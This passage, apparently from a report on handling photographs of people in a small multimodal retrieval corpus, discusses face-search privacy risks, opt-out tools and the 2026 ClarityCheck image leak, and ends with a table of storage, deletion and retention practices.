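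Face search makes a search tool more useful both to people looking for photographs of themselves and to people trying to identify strangers. PimEyes' *Face Recognition Search Engine and Reverse Image Search* invites people to find where their pictures appear online and protect their privacy, and describes the service as "available for everyone". Michigan Public (2023) reported that PimEyes finds photographs people didn't know existed, such as ones in which they are in the background at a restaurant or concert. A passer-by needs this kind of search to find such pictures. The same report describes TikTok users combining PimEyes with other tools to identify a random cameraman at a Taylor Swift concert.

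Asking users to promise that they are searching for themselves does little because, as Arntz notes, a checkbox can't stop someone from lying. An operator could demand a live selfie and show only matching faces, but that would mean collecting users' faces and running face recognition on everyone in the corpus. A tool could instead accept a copy of a photograph and report only whether the corpus contains it. This wouldn't reveal new pictures of a stranger, but it would have the same drawback for passers-by as a membership test.

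A small laboratory has a simpler option. The woman can write that she was in the market square on a certain Saturday, and staff can look through the pictures of that square and send her only a crop of the person who fits her description. They would still need to check that she is that person, perhaps on a short, unrecorded video call. Searching by hand like this would be impossible with billions of images.

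Hugging Face, which hosts CommonPool's table, has integrated a tool from the company Spawning that lets people search a dataset and remove their information. Hong and colleagues object that people have to know their information might be there, then find and remove it themselves. That work grows with every new dataset. Opt-out tools are worth offering, but a curator can't take a lack of requests as evidence that nobody minds.

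### Security and retention

In August 2026 the security researcher Jeremiah Fowler reported that ClarityCheck, a people-search service, had left 9,042,977 image files in cloud storage that anyone could open without a password. TechRadar covered the leak under the headline *Over 9 million facial recognition images leaked in major breach*, although ClarityCheck says it doesn't use facial recognition.

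Fowler looked at a limited sample of the pictures and concluded that users had apparently uploaded them for reverse image searches or identity checks, according to Information Security Buzz, so they don't seem to have come from a web crawl. Many of the people pictured probably didn't upload the images themselves, since the service exists to identify strangers. 9to5Mac's *ClarityCheck people-finder left millions of face photos exposed, likely without their knowledge* quotes Fowler as saying that many of the pictures may have come from private profiles, dating apps and screenshots. Nobody has published a count of the people affected, and the image total includes cropped and resized duplicates.

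The case is therefore good evidence about the pictures that users send to a search system, though not about retrieval corpora. A multimodal RAG system also receives such pictures, and if it saves them, it can build up a second collection of strangers' faces that no curator has reviewed.

ClarityCheck disputed that the files were "publicly exposed". According to Slashdot's *Reverse-Lookup Service Exposed Millions of Photos of People's Faces*, which reproduces parts of a WIRED report, the company argued that opening them required a specific address that ordinary searches wouldn't reveal. An obscure address keeps out casual visitors, but the address was in the public code of ClarityCheck's own website.

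TechRadar reported that the company acted quickly, but WIRED reported in more detail that Fowler's early warnings failed, the files seemed to have been open for months, and the company closed access only after WIRED contacted it in July. Fowler found no sign of misuse, but he had no access logs to check, according to The Next Web's *A “private and secure” face-search tool left 9 million photos exposed*.

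A separate fault let anyone enter a name in certain ClarityCheck web addresses and get possible email addresses, phone numbers and home addresses. The reports don't link these details to particular photographs. If a corpus stores pictures with captions that name people, a similar leak could expose faces and names together.

Fowler recommends encryption, access limited by role, multi-factor authentication and storage that can't be reached from the internet. Encryption alone may not be enough, because a storage service can automatically decrypt a file for anyone its settings allow. For a small laboratory, the most useful check is to try to open a stored picture from a computer that isn't logged in. Hong and colleagues kept the images from their audit on a secure server. They also reworded the captions they published as examples and made sure that searching for the new wording didn't lead to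 the originals.

ClarityCheck promised in its terms to delete uploaded images after 14 days, but Fowler found files with older timestamps. This suggests that nobody was checking whether deletion worked, though the timestamps don't show why the files remained. A daily script that reports the age of the oldest file would catch most failures of this kind. A laboratory could delete users' pictures as soon as the system has answered, and rejected search results once the corpus is built. It has better reasons to keep the final corpus, since other researchers may need to check its results, but it should still set a date to review that decision.

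### Practices for a small research corpus

A team with a few thousand images could take these steps in order. Only the first has direct experimental support, and those experiments used text rather than images.

| Practice | Risk it reduces | Tested or recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Keep pictures of people out of any model training | Influence that nobody can easily remove | Tested on text by Min and colleagues |
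| Give each entry one number, and attach it to every file, embedding, caption and log record | Leftover pieces after a deletion | Recommended |
| Store the originals privately, and try to open one while logged out | Strangers copying the collection | Recommended |
| Publish files only for pictures with nobody identifiable, and share the rest on request | Copies that the team can't trace | Recommended |
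| Set deletion dates, and check the age of the oldest file | Pictures kept after they have served their purpose | Recommended |
| Search by perceptual hash and by embedding before confirming a deletion | Surviving near-copies | Recommended; Ren and colleagues used hashes to reject duplicates |
| Add a harmless test picture, delete it, restore a backup and search for it | Faults in the deletion process | Recommended |
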